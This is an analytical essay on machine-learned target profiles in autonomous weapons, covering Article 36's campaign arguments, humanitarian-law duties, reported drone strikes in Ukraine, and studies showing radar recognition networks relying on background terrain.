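# Machine-learned target profiles in autonomous weapons and the problem of inexplicable targeting

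## What is a target profile, and what must a commander know about it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets from sensor data and strikes them without further human intervention. The category is older than artificial intelligence and includes naval mines and the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Every autonomous weapon has a target profile, which is the stored set of conditions under which it applies force, chiefly a pattern of sensor data that represents the target. Traditionally, engineers wrote the profile as a rule about weight, heat, sound or radar echo. Some recent weapons use profiles that an algorithm derived from example images, and campaigners object that a commander may have no way to understand such a profile or foresee what else will trigger the weapon.

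Richard Moyes based a proposal for regulation on the target profile in an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. The organisation shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check the legality of new weapons. It belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They direct much of their lobbying at the states that meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus.

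### Striking a place and striking a description

Moyes's paper reduces all these weapons to three steps. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the result meets certain conditions. No person acts between the first step and the last. People decide beforehand the area in which the weapon will operate and how long it will stay active.

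With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, the commander judges that the enemy is at a certain place at a certain time and orders force there and then. The intelligence may be wrong or the shell may fall short, but the weapon needs no model of the target because a person has already decided where and when to strike. With a mine or a missile-defence system, the commander instead chooses a type of target, and the time and place of the attack depend on what comes along and matches it.

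Armed forces have good reasons to want this, since it lets them attack things whose position they do not know, react faster than a person could, and keep an area under threat for as long as the weapon stays active. But no later step catches an error in the analysis. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal strike, whereas one by software that only recommends targets does harm if a person acts on it.

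### What falls inside the profile

The landmine is the simplest case. Its target profile is a weight threshold. A common anti-personnel mine goes off when something presses on it with more than 10 kg, and in the 2019 paper's example an anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kg. These figures are only indicative. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast recorded two years later, gives 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its design, as one meant to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but the spring inside responds to any sufficient weight, so a goat or a tractor can also set it off.

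The things the user means to attack form one set, *T*, and the things that match the profile form another, *P*. Where the sets overlap, the weapon does what its user wanted. Something in *P* but outside *T* is a false positive, which the weapon strikes although the user did not mean to attack it. A false negative is a real target that the weapon lets pass because it is in *T* but outside *P*. The overlap varies a great deal between weapons. If a torpedo carries the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship, its *P* hardly extends beyond *T*, while the *P* of an anti-personnel mine includes nearly everything that walks or drives.

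Narrowing the profile removes false positives, but it can also exclude real targets. Raising a mine's threshold from 10 kg to 150 kg takes almost all pedestrians out of *P*. Raising it to several tonnes to spare family cars would also let light military vehicles drive over the mine unharmed. Subtler sensors have the same problem because real targets vary. A tank that has stood for hours with its engine off gives out little heat, so a profile that requires a close match to a running engine will miss it. Cruder profiles catch more of the real targets and more of everything else, which is why Article 36 wants tighter limits on where and when people use them.

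The paper's other main example is a weapon that seeks the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander wants to use it to destroy enemy armour in an area where civilian vehicles also drive. Suppose the area contains *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles, all of them match the target profile, and the weapon is equally likely to encounter any of them first. A single shot then hits a military vehicle with probability *m*/(*m* + *c*). With four military and twelve civilian vehicles, that probability is one in four, even if the weapon works as designed.

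Moyes notes that the gap between intent and performance is more likely to produce an unintended outcome the longer a weapon operates and the more objects it encounters. For example, if each passing civilian object had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match after a thousand encounters would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Article 36 asks that commanders know what will and will not trigger force in practice, including unintended objects, but not that they know the sensor values or the code. This might be called functional understanding, and somebody has to produce it through testing and pass it on. If a manufacturer tests the engine-seeking weapon only against armoured vehicles and then tells the army that it targets armoured vehicles, every test result may be accurate, but the commander will still not know that the weapon can also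 target civilian lorries.

### What the law requires a commander to foresee

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people, and three of these duties depend on foresight. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what they feasibly can to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

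A commander firing a shell can try to meet these duties for one place at one moment, but an autonomous weapon may strike at places and times the commander did not choose. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for this law, states that users must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon. This assessment must cover whoever or whatever might trigger a strike, across the whole area and period of operation, and must allow for changes that users can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

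The ICRC also considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could trigger it, and which ones. It calls this "tantamount to blind firing", even if the weapon hits only tanks. This is an interpretation that no court has to follow, and the ICRC acknowledges divergent views on what counts as an "attack" and when one begins. But the core of it is hard to dispute, because nobody can weigh expected civilian harm without some idea of which civilian objects the weapon will strike.

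Even a weapon that recognises objects accurately can strike the wrong ones, because an object's legal status often depends on its use. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, so its shape is a fair guide to its status. A utility truck becomes a military objective while soldiers use it, and the ICRC points out that a weapon set to strike such trucks runs a high risk of hitting similar ones full of fleeing civilians. A recogniser that correctly identified every truck would still make this error whenever it detected a similar truck carrying civilians. The ICRC therefore proposes confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Armed forces typically use them this way at present, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always under a human supervisor who can intervene.

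An earlier check is the weapon review required by the treaty's Article 36. When a party develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. States run these reviews themselves. The review is the natural time to ask what falls inside a profile, but campaigners doubt that it is enough. They call for meaningful human control, which means that people should understand the weapon and its context, and limit its use, well enough to make real legal and moral judgements about each attack.

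### How training produces a profile

None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the CCW's expert group has mostly treated AI as optional. But machine learning changes how the profile is created.

A recognition model begins as a formula with many adjustable values, often millions. Developers gather images, and people label each one as showing a tank, a lorry or neither. During training, the software repeatedly computes a score for each category from an image's pixels, measures how far the scores are from the human label, and shifts each adjustable value slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes, the scores agree with most of the labels. The developers then test the model on images it was not trained on, fix the values and load the model onto the weapon.

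The war in Ukraine supplies a large amount of such material. The Ukrainian news report *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) describes more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage that the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence offers in labelled form to arms developers. The footage covers vehicle types, airborne objects and ground activity in varied weather and terrain.

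The model assigns each image *x* from its camera a score *s*(*x*) for "tank", and the designers pick a threshold *t*. The profile is then "strike if *s*(*x*) > *t*", which has the same form as "strike if the weight exceeds 10 kg". The threshold also behaves the same way, since raising it excludes more look-alikes but also more real tanks.

The two rules differ in the quantity on the left-hand side. Everyone understands weight, so anyone can use the mine's rule to list in advance what will set it off. The score comes from a long calculation over pixels, and no one chose the settings of that calculation one by one. No engineer specified that a tank has tracks and a turret, and the system may have learned some other pattern that happened to appear with tanks in the training footage. Whether this puts the profile beyond a commander's understanding is disputed.

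### Learned recognition in fielded weapons

Most of the learned recognition now in use at the Ukrainian front operates after a person has picked the target. A typical example is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight. The drone carries a neural network that uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. The pilot steers towards a target and selects it, and a red flash on the monitor confirms the lock. The drone can then fly the last 500 metres by itself, which makes it hard to jam. Because a person chose the target, this is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, which excludes mere "locking on". The target in the test was a dilapidated car with an employee at the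 wheel. The pilot's choice determined what the drone went after, and the software did not restrict it to military vehicles.

Operators choose the target a little earlier with the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. An account in the AI Incident Database describes a strike on a warehouse in Borysivka, where people chose the building and the drone lost contact with its pilots during the descent, kept its course and exploded against an outer wall. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) also describes the Bumblebee as a weapon that its operators point at a target. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, recounts a night mission in which people gave three Ukrainian drones a target zone around a Russian position and the drones' software determined when to strike.

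In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. That may already have been slightly out of date. Сизов relays an account that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, gave New Scientist of an experiment near Bakhmut around mid-2024. The drones entered an assigned area, lost their link to the operator, and then searched for and attacked targets with no person involved. Searchers later found wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The account relies on the developers' word, and Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

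The evidence is better for a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times investigated. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings. Operators sent a Molniya drone towards a particular petrol station. On the final stretch, its software selected the exact target using a learned profile, apparently of propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing three civilians.

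The evidence that the drones were autonomous is circumstantial but fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, that none of the group of about six was transmitting, and that investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but its article does not show the one that killed the three people.

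As far as anyone has established, the drone hit a building because it could not steer around it, so the deaths do not demonstrate a recognition error. A drone with a simple written rule could have done the same. The choice of profile is more troubling. Propane tanks stand at petrol stations and behind houses, and nothing in their appearance marks one as a military objective, so limiting attacks to military objectives depended entirely on where the operators sent the drone. According to The Insider, the computer's data was unencrypted, and researchers could read from the code which categories of object the developers had trained the system to attack. Those categories identify the intended targets, but not which other objects in a city would score high enough for the system to classify them as propane tanks.

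## Why do campaigners say a machine-learned profile cannot be understood?

A commander who uses a learned profile may know no more about its false positives than the researchers who examined the Zaporizhzhia drones did. Richard Moyes had identified this problem years earlier. His argument, assembled from Article 36's August 2019 paper and the 2021 podcast by Minor and colleagues, runs as follows:

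1. To judge an attack, a commander must know what will trigger the weapon, including objects that nobody means to attack.
2. When training produces the profile, people may be unable to identify the features that trigger recognition.
3. Without knowing those features, people cannot easily work out what else has them, because a false positive may look nothing like the target to a human eye.
4. Therefore the commander cannot know what else the weapon may strike, and cannot judge the likely effects of the attack.

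Moyes hedges the middle step of this argument, writing that it "may not be possible" to identify the features and that this would make false positives "very difficult" to determine. He describes a serious risk of ignorance without trying to prove that every learned profile is beyond understanding. He cites a June 2019 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, in which the ICRC observed that existing air-defence systems generally use simple, rule-based software and warned that learned target recognition could bring "a new dimension of unpredictability".

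### Why the hidden features matter

Moyes concedes that a commander needs to know only the practical implications of a profile, not its sensor values. Hidden features are therefore a problem only because they leave people ignorant of the false positives. If testers could produce a dependable list of false positives without knowing those features, the commander would have everything Moyes says a commander needs.

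The 2019 paper is not entirely consistent on this point. Moyes asks states whether they would accept a learned profile if the commander did not know which physical characteristics it matches, and separately whether they would accept one if the commander did not know what else might fall within it. Given his concession, only the second gap in knowledge should be decisive. Presumably he means that a commander need not know the exact temperature that triggers a heat-seeking weapon but should at least know that the weapon responds to heat.

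When a profile is a written rule, people can tell where to look for errors from the physical quantity it uses, though they do not always use this knowledge well. Elizabeth Minor, Moyes's colleague at Article 36, noted in the podcast that missile-defence systems have hit civilian aircraft that fell within their profiles.

A tester who does not know the features of a learned profile has to guess what to test, and will probably try objects that look like tanks, such as bulldozers and self-propelled guns. Moyes warns that resemblance may be a poor guide. To take an invented example, if a model had come to rely on a certain pattern of shadow on mud, a tester might never think to try the objects that cast such shadows.

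Moyes also argued that a system could be "extremely reliable at identifying tanks" while its users knew very little about its false positives. Testers can measure how well a model recognises tanks by showing it tanks, and armies use a limited number of types of tank. To measure false positives fully, testers would have to show the model everything else it might encounter, which has no clear limit.

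### A worked example

Suppose an area holds 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. A group of autonomous drones will encounter each vehicle once and has enough munitions to strike every vehicle that matches the target profile. In tests, the model recognised 99% of tanks and wrongly matched 0.1% of civilian vehicles. The commander therefore expects the drones to strike 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 tanks and 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 civilian vehicles, so about nine strikes in ten would hit a tank.

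Now suppose that 100 of the civilian vehicles are farm machines of a kind that nobody included in the tests, and that 40% of them match the profile. The other 1,900 vehicles match at the tested rate. The expected number of civilian vehicles struck is then

100 × 0.4 + 1,900 × 0.001 = 41.9,

or about 42, and only about one strike in three would hit a tank. The test results were accurate for the vehicles that the testers used. The error came from applying a rate measured on one mix of vehicles to another.

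A commander who knew about the farm machines could wait until after the harvest, choose a different area or use another weapon. Knowing only the 0.1% figure, the commander would see no reason to do so, and would weigh the loss of two civilian vehicles when the true expected loss was 42.

The numbers do not show that real models have blind spots this large. A careless test of a written profile could also miss the farm machines. But an engineer with a written heat profile could ask whether a combine harvester's engine gives out as much heat as a tank's, and so find the problem without testing a harvester.

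One remedy is to teach the weapon to recognise farm machines and hold its fire. Moyes is sceptical of this kind of remedy in the 2019 paper, which usually uses ambulances as the example. In case of doubt, IHL presumes that people and ordinary civilian objects are civilian, whereas a weapon with a stored list of protected things withholds fire only from what is on the list, which shifts the burden to civilians to be recognisable. This exclusion profile also makes its own errors, and the commander has to understand how it interacts with the target profile. A more basic difficulty with the farm machines is that developers can exclude only the false positives they already know about.

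Moyes accepts that some exclusions could be manageable, such as a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. But he suggests a rule that commanders should not count on such functions when estimating civilian harm.

Developers may also have reasons to tolerate false positives. Moyes pointed out in the podcast that anti-armour weapons are expensive, and that no army wants one to drop to the ground unused because a tank stood in the shade of a tree. With a learned profile, the simplest way to prevent this is to lower the score threshold, which also produces more false positives.

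### Changing profiles and profiles of people

Campaign material often combines the argument about hidden features with complaints about profiles that change while the weapon is in use and about bias in profiles that represent people. Only the argument about hidden features, which concerns profiles that developers train and then freeze before use, depends on opacity. If engineers could tell which features the trained model uses, a frozen profile would present the same problem as a weight threshold or a heat signature, and users could manage it in the same way.

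A profile that changes after activation would be objectionable even if everyone could understand it. A mine might, for example, lower its own trigger threshold from 150 kg to 100 kg after recording the local traffic. Any soldier can understand both numbers, but the commander approved a mine that triggers at 150 kg. Moyes argues that a legal judgement made beforehand would no longer concern the weapon's actual operating conditions. He does not object to changing a profile between uses if people understand and approve the new one.

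Moyes also foresees a loophole: a state could approve a weapon's capacity for change in its weapon review, then argue that no later change alters the weapon, and so never review the new profile. He thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review. Concern about such weapons extends beyond campaigners. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, and in 2019 Germany defined them as systems that work without predefined goals.

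The complaint about bias applies to weapons that target people. Moyes warns that training data can unintentionally make a model more likely to classify people as targets by age, race or gender. If states refuse to ban the targeting of people altogether, he suggests prohibiting profiles based on such characteristics, including profiles whose development could inadvertently produce the same effect. Opacity can hide the cause of this bias, but testers can detect it from outside the model by comparing error rates between groups.

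Campaigners would prefer a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) calls for one "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". The ban would cover even a weapon whose profile of a human being was perfectly transparent and unbiased. The coalition's main reason is moral, since it holds that killing people on the basis of sensor data treats them as objects. Its legal reason is that a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected, and it thinks a machine cannot judge this case by case. A weapon aimed at tanks would not fall under the ban just because tanks have crews.

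Campaigners use opacity as a supporting argument for a ban on targeting people, because nobody may be able to explain why a complex system targeted certain people. But a state could accept that ban, along with a ban on profiles that change in use, and still field a drone with a fixed, opaque profile of a tank. Any rule against that drone has to rest on the argument about hidden features.

### From "black box" to case by case

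Campaigners have worded such a rule in several ways. In August 2019, Moyes suggested prohibiting weapons whose triggering conditions people cannot effectively understand, and requiring users to know which non-military objects might fall within a profile. He did not propose a ban on machine learning, but he noted that this requirement would have implications for profiles built with it.

In a November 2019 policy note, Article 36 (2019) proposed prohibiting target profiles built through machine learning "such that commanders do not know" the conditions under which the weapon will apply force, and so cannot assess what will produce false positives. This wording would allow a learned profile that commanders did understand. The note separately lists profiles that change in use without a commander's approval.

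*Regulating autonomy in weapons systems*, an Article 36 leaflet on the Stop Killer Robots website, drops the condition. It calls for a treaty to prohibit "black box" systems, including those "where target profiles are constructed through 'machine learning'" and those whose profiles might change in use. It argues that users could not sufficiently control the implications of such systems in a specific use. The leaflet would allow, with restrictions, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, which seeks particular signatures within a set area, and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles.

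The leaflet is undated, but Minor and Moyes (2020) announced it as new on Article 36's website on 21 October 2020. Taken literally, it would ban every learned profile, however well users understood it. This was probably a simplification, since the leaflet is a short illustrated guide that also classifies the Terminator, and a more careful paper from the same month does not single out machine learning. That paper, *‘Autonomous’ weapons* (Minor, 2020), proposes prohibiting systems whose complexity prevents users from sufficiently understanding the range of outcomes. In the podcast, recorded five months later, Moyes accepted that machine learning can be effective for recognising objects but objected to profiles that come from opaque processes.

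Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General dated 8 May 2024, proposes a general rule that users must sufficiently understand a weapon, including the conditions that would trigger it. It also proposes a ban on weapons that do not allow such understanding. It gives the example of machine learning used to develop a profile of an enemy tank. Whether a particular form of machine learning is acceptable would depend on the agreed rule, on how that form works, and on what its outputs imply for the operation of the weapon.

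The reasoning is that a treaty should be short and outlast the technology of its day, and that states should assess particular techniques afterwards, partly through weapon reviews. This is more defensible than banning machine learning outright, because the term covers many methods, some fairly easy to interpret. But whoever applies the treaty would have the difficult task of deciding what "sufficiently" means. In the worked example, one reviewer might accept the 0.1% false-positive rate as sufficient understanding, and another might reject it because nobody had tested farm machines. Moyes objected in 2019 that weapon reviews check weapons only against existing obligations. A treaty would add the missing obligation, but each state would still judge its own weapons.

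The submission pairs the duty to understand with duties to evaluate the place of use and to limit the area and duration of the weapon's operation. These limits reduce harm even when the duty to understand is not met. If the commander in the example confined the drones to a tenth of the area, with the same mix of vehicles, the expected number of civilian vehicles struck would fall from 42 to about 4, even if no one knew about the farm machines. The number of tanks struck would fall by the same proportion, so the limit would reduce the damage without making the weapon better at distinguishing tanks from civilian vehicles.

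A few months later, Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) described "functional understanding" as an overarching requirement and added that users need a weapon to be adequately predictable and explainable to have it. This goes further than Moyes's 2019 concession, when he asked only for knowledge of the practical implications, but Article 36 does not specify what kind of explanation would be adequate.

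### The position in 2025 and 2026

The current general policy of the Stop Killer Robots coalition is close to the 2024 submission. The coalition's undated page, *Our policies*, calls for a ban on weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Its examples are weapons whose users cannot limit the area or duration of operation, and weapons whose mission parameters, such as the type of target, could change without human approval. The page does not mention machine learning, though the policy would require users to understand how a weapon works.

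The coalition is still concerned about frozen profiles. Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organisation PAX spoke for it at the UN talks in September 2025, and PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) reproduces the statement. Boer objected that merely limiting "real-time machine learning" would not prevent a loss of understanding and control. Such a limit would apply to weapons that learn during use, but not to those whose training ended beforehand.

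Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), the coalition's statement to the UN meeting in March 2026, says that understanding a weapon's effects depends partly on explainability, and that many of the more complex systems could not be under meaningful human control. It also argues that simulations can indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave. A frozen neural network is normally deterministic, since it always gives the same image the same score, but it is hardly simple, so it does not fit neatly into this category. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), made the same day, calls users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, had asked in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) for explainability to return to the UN draft.

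Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, published in August 2026, recommends strengthening the UN text, starting treaty negotiations and prohibiting weapons that target people. It makes no separate demand about machine-learned profiles, so it does not renew the leaflet's call for a ban.

In March 2026, Article 36 addressed software that recommends targets to people. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using such software until international rules are in place. For autonomous weapons, they refer readers to the organisation's existing proposals, which leaves the case-by-case test of 2024 unchanged.

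## Can testing take the place of explanation?

One argument for relying on tests is that soldiers already depend on many things they cannot explain. A gunner does not need to understand the chemistry of propellant, and a dog handler cannot say how the dog recognises explosives, but both need to know how often the propellant or the dog fails. By the same reasoning, a commander needs to know a learned profile's measured error rate, and an account of its inner workings would add nothing to act on. Richard Moyes accepts part of this argument, since he asks only that commanders know a profile's practical implications. The dispute is therefore over whether tests can give commanders that knowledge.

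### What error-free trials prove

Suppose testers show a weapon's recognition software 3,000 civilian vehicles and it never takes one for a tank. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After *n* trials without an error, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ ≈ 3/*n*.

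Bringing the limit down to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a single error among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but video frames are rarely independent. If the 3,000 images show only 30 vehicles, with a hundred frames of each, and the software treats every frame of a vehicle alike, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

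The vehicles in the test must also be a random sample of those the weapon will encounter. A random sample from the whole country can still miss the farm machines in the earlier example. If harvesters make up one in 5,000 vehicles nationwide, a sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of containing none, yet in a farming district in August, one in 20 vehicles may be a harvester.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that armies have good reason to retrain models on new data from the front, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes to the data or the training can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so testers cannot assume that the old error rate applies to the new version.

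Artillery is easier to test because engineers know what affects a shell's flight, such as wind, temperature and barrel wear, and can vary each on a range. Testers of a learned target profile have no such list, so they may vary the weather and the target's paint but omit the factor that matters.

### Recognising vehicles from the ground around them

In a popular story about neural networks, a tank detector turns out to have learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story's details vary, and nobody seems to have traced it to a documented experiment, but radar researchers have thoroughly documented a similar fault.

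Their main benchmark is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that a US programme collected in the 1990s. Networks now identify about 99% of its test images correctly. Researchers warned as early as 2004 that the ground around the vehicles inflates such scores, and the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists the similarity between training and test backgrounds among the dataset's major deficiencies. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, explain that the collectors often recorded every image of a vehicle type against the same background. An earlier team trained a network using only the ground in the images, and it identified the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

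In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network and added a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and images showing only that square. For the last column of the table, Shaya trained the networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a factory area, a city and woodland.

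| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same terrain | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing at random | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network without the vehicle was given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide at the edge of the image, and it was still right almost three times in four. The third row probably overstates the vehicle's contribution a little, because the square measured 80 by 80 pixels, while a typical ATRNet-STAR vehicle fits a box of 45 by 45, so the square also included a good deal of ground.

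A network shown only the ground has to use it, which does not prove that a network shown the whole image does the same. The results on new terrain are better evidence. Networks that saw only the square were eight points more accurate there than networks that saw the whole image, so the surroundings had been misleading the networks that saw them. An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, described by Shaya, also suggests that networks rely on the ground. They trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then removed the ground from the test images, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the edited images were unlike those the network was trained on.

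More specialised training did not fix the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model that its developers first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, the same as the other network, so the standard score showed no difference between them. With the vehicle blanked out, however, SARATR-X still scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the other network.

To test the effect of gaps in training data, Shaya also trained networks on images of 30 vehicle models at two radar angles and of ten other models at only one, then tested them on all 40 at the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified only 9% of the images of the ten models and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Shaya did not report the scores behind these labels, so a weapon with a high score threshold might not have fired in some of these cases.

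These experiments don't measure how often a profile for tanks matches tractors. Their networks had to pick a vehicle from a fixed list, and they used imaging radar, while most of the drones in Ukraine carry cameras. But testers of target profiles face the same risk that a test confined to familiar terrain will miss a large drop in accuracy on other terrain. The whole-image network in the last column scored 96.8% on unseen images from the two kinds of terrain it was trained on, but 22.8% elsewhere.

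Shaya's method gives some support to the case for testing, since blanking out parts of the images took two extra training runs per dataset and required no theory of the network's inner workings. But Shaya knew to blank out the ground because twenty years of earlier work had pointed to it. A tester with a new model and a new sensor has no such work to draw on.

### What explanation methods can show

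Explanation methods are one source of such hints. Grad-CAM, a common one, draws a heat map over an image to show which regions contributed most to a category's score. Shaya recounts that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied it to a network that was 97.6% accurate on MSTAR and found that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

Another method uses Shapley values, from game theory, to compare the model's score with and without each region, over every combination of the others, and credit each region with its average contribution. Li, Yang and colleagues used it to divide the credit among vehicle, shadow and ground in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023). They also found that starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs reduced reliance on the ground. Shaya's main network also started that way, but it still scored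 73.3% from the ground alone.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model detects there. If the map highlights a tank's turret, the model may be responding to the long barrel, the outline or the brightness of the metal, and each of these would produce different false positives. Testers would need to try cranes and drainpipes if the model responds to the barrel, but grain silos if it responds to bright metal. The map also describes only one image, whereas a commander needs to know how the model will classify objects that nobody has photographed yet.

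Some saliency maps depend very little on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained values with random ones, which erases its learning. Some popular methods still produced almost the same map, so the map must have come largely from the image itself. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but a map can pass this test and still misrepresent how the model works. Shapley values have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what the researcher puts in place of a missing region.

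This makes explainability an awkward legal standard. A developer could satisfy a loose requirement with attractive heat maps that don't improve the commander's understanding. A strict requirement for a faithful and complete explanation would probably exclude most learned profiles in use today. Explanation methods are more useful to testers, who can use a heat map to form a hypothesis and check it by experiment.

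### If better recognition would spare civilians

The heat-seeking weapon described earlier strikes any vehicle with a running engine. A learned profile that matched only one civilian vehicle in a thousand would be far better, whether or not anyone could explain it, and a rule that banned it would lead to more deaths. People also make targeting mistakes. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) that he authorised fire when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

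Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in those reports might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He also predicts that no amount of data or computing power will change this, but recognition software has improved fast enough to make that prediction risky. Still, software that helps a person decide could provide much of the benefit without striking anyone by itself.

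The argument from precision also requires a false-positive rate from the place where the army will use the weapon, and Shaya's results show how badly a rate from elsewhere can mislead. Armies may not use a more accurate weapon in the same places as the old one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings. If a new profile halves the false-positive rate but the army sends the weapon where there are four times as many civilian vehicles, it can be expected to strike twice as many of them.

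### Places without civilians

An opaque profile does less harm where there is little to mistake for a target. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and in the open ocean. The legal scholar Joshua Hughes likewise finds, in a chapter written around 2019, that using deep learning for target recognition would be lawful in some very narrow circumstances.

A commander who doesn't know what a profile might match can sometimes do without an explanation by assuming that the weapon will strike every object that enters the area, and then asking whether that would be acceptable. It might be in an empty stretch of sea, but it would not be if two fishing boats were working there, and the commander would then need to know whether the profile matches fishing boats.

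Campaigners can accept most of this, since Article 36 has long asked for limits on where and for how long such weapons operate. The safety comes from the restriction, which works equally well with a crude profile. The restriction also has to hold for as long as the weapon is active, and ferries and neutral merchant ships cross open water. It is less clear whether Article 36's proposed ban would still apply. A state could argue that its commanders understand an opaque weapon well enough if they treat everything in the area as a possible target, and the 2024 proposal does not settle the point.

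### Whether weapon reviews are enough

Defenders of existing law say it already covers the problem. It forbids attacks with weapons that people cannot direct at a specific military objective, so reviewers who find a weapon's effects unforeseeable should reject it, with or without a new treaty.

Article 36 replies that reviews are national and test weapons only against existing rules, which do not specify how much a user must know about false positives. A reviewer who agreed with the ICRC that attacking without this knowledge amounts to blind firing would reject many opaque profiles, and existing law would then achieve most of what Article 36 wants. But without a treaty rule, reviewers are free to disagree with the ICRC.

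Hughes doubts that reviewers could apply the standard even if they agreed on it. He warns that deep learning can appear to work as intended when it does not, and that it makes it harder for operators, commanders and reviewers to carry out their legal duties. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning for target recognition unless it can understand the context of targeting decisions and be explained. This is stricter than Article 36's case-by-case test, which requires understanding from the user but not from the machine.

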